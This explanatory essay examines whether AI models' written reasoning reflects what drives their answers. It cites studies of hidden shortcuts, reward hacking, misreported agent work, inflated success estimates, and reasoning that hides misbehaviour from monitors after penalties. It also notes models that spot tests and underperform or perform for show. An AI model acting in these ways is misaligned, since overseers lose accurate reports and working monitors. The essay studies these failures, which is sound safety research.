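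### Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer. One way to check is to plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

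Another method is to change something the model claims to rely on and see whether its answer changes. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) did this with seven models and four sets of legal tasks. In one task, a model read the facts of a human rights case and decided whether the state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life. The researchers then kept the facts the same but asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture. The models had to name the law they were relying on, and across the tasks they named the right one in 67% to 100% of responses. But switching between these two articles changed the verdict in only 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model.

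Some of the unchanged verdicts were legitimate, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Rewording the question without changing its meaning also altered the verdict in 14% to 23% of cases, so some of the changes were probably noise. The lowest figures, 0% to 22%, came from a task in which the researchers replaced only the name of a precedent. A model that based its answer on the surrounding text would be expected to give the same answer. The study is more convincing as evidence that naming a law doesn't show a model relied on it than as a measure of how often models are unfaithful.

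Sadhu and colleagues also describe work by Li and colleagues (2026), who used models' internal activity to identify the answer a model had settled on at each step of its reasoning. That answer matched the one in the written reasoning on only 61.9% of steps.

An examiner may also find nothing to object to in a model's written reasoning. *why do models task game*, an investigation mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, looked at cases where models misrepresented the work they had done. Their reasoning often showed no plan to deceive, and a typical line was "Let me summarize what I've done." Models that cheated more on agentic tasks were also more likely to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a software tool that doesn't exist. An agent might likewise give an inflated estimate of its success after reasoning that looks innocent.

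A model's stated confidence may not depend much on the analysis written before it. Damani and colleagues trained a model to be better calibrated, and it kept most of its gain in calibration when they removed the analysis.

Written reasoning that leaves out some influences can still be informative about others. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading a coding agent's reasoning can reveal far more misbehaviour than watching its actions alone. For one type of cheating, Naru News reports detection rates of 95% with the reasoning and 60% without it. A model also has little to work out in writing when a planted hint gives it the answer, whereas a long repair job may depend more on its written steps.

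### A penalty applied to the reasoning by accident

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a training penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

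Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The accident affected a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. Someone who judged this model by its reasoning alone would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter.

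If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took roughly 126 at the end. The number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46, but the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop in shortcut-related wording therefore probably came from the model saying less about the shortcuts it mentioned, or using milder words, rather than from not mentioning them at all.

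In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from view, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty changed the wording, but not that it caused the extra shortcuts. Models often find more shortcuts as training goes on, and the quoted passage doesn't include how common they became in the other run.

Penalising reasoning can change behaviour somewhat. In the OpenAI research that Naru News describes, a model trained with such a penalty cheated less often, but it still cheated and stopped mentioning it. A penalty for admitting to a shortcut is also an especially bad incentive, since it encourages the model to hide the shortcut. A reward for a complete and accurate account would encourage disclosure, as long as the grader could tell when something was missing. Shao and colleagues tried something similar with their proof verifier, and the graded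 analyses improved but the scores became no more accurate.

### More cautious explanations of confidence

Google's run did not penalise confidence, so applying its result to self-prediction requires a further inference. A hypothetical coding agent shows what could go wrong. It attempts 100 bugs, fixes 30, and writes a short explanation with each estimate of its success. Before anyone grades the explanations, the agent gives a warning that part of the patch is untested for 80% of its failures (56 patches) and 30% of its successes (9 patches). Only 14% of the patches with a warning work, compared with 60% of the others, so the warnings are useful to a reader.

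Suppose a grader now gives higher marks to explanations that mention untested code. The easiest way for the agent to earn them is to include that warning every time. All 100 explanations would then sound careful, but the warning would no longer distinguish the patches that work from those that don't. The agent's stated estimates might not change. Even if they all fell, the agent would be no better at telling its good patches from its bad ones.

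This need not happen. Having to write about untested code might lead the agent to test it, and a good grader would check whether each warning was true of the patch. The forecasting tournament gives some reason for doubt, because process-accountable forecasters wrote more persuasive reasons without forecasting more accurately. But the tournament's graders, like the forecasters, did not know how the events would turn out.

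A researcher could check this using the legal study's method. If the agent explains a low estimate by saying that the tests don't cover the fault, the researcher can add a test that does, confirm that it passes, and ask for the estimate again. If the estimate stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reason given.

### Scoring actions, and reading without rewarding

An agent's log records which files it read and which tests it ran, so an examiner can score its process directly instead of relying on the agent's own account. Google's figures for silent shortcuts depended on this kind of evidence, because the shortcuts appeared in the solutions but not in the reasoning.

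An examiner can also check whether the estimate responded properly to what the agent found. Suppose an agent gives its patch a 60% chance, then runs a test that 90% of working patches and 50% of broken ones pass. If the patch passes, the chance should rise to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 73%.

If the patch fails the test, the chance that it works should fall to 23%. An examiner can tell without reading the agent's explanation that it has handled the evidence badly if it reports 95% after a pass or still reports 60% after a failure. But the method requires a record of how often working and broken patches pass similar tests.

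Agents can also perform observable steps just for show. The tournament's process score counted clicks and links, and an agent that earned points for running tests could run many irrelevant ones. It is better to score whether a test covers the fault, but that requires the same judgement that makes reasoning hard to grade.

The alternative is to read the reasoning without rewarding or penalising it. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A team could use the text to adjust an agent's estimate or to decide which patches to review. Moran and Whiting's classifier sometimes predicted success from models' reasoning better than the models did themselves, so using the text this way could give users better forecasts. But if reading the reasoning has no consequences for the agent, it is monitoring rather than accountability, and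 gives no reason to expect the agent's own estimates to improve.

Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward never evaluates the reasoning directly.

Models often identify a situation as a possible test, and Google's safety report has a section on this and on deliberate underperformance. Telling an agent that someone will examine its estimate suggests that it is being tested. The agent might then give careful estimates in tests and inflated ones in ordinary work. To find out whether accountability has improved its self-predictions, researchers should also collect estimates from routine tasks where nothing suggests that anyone will examine them.
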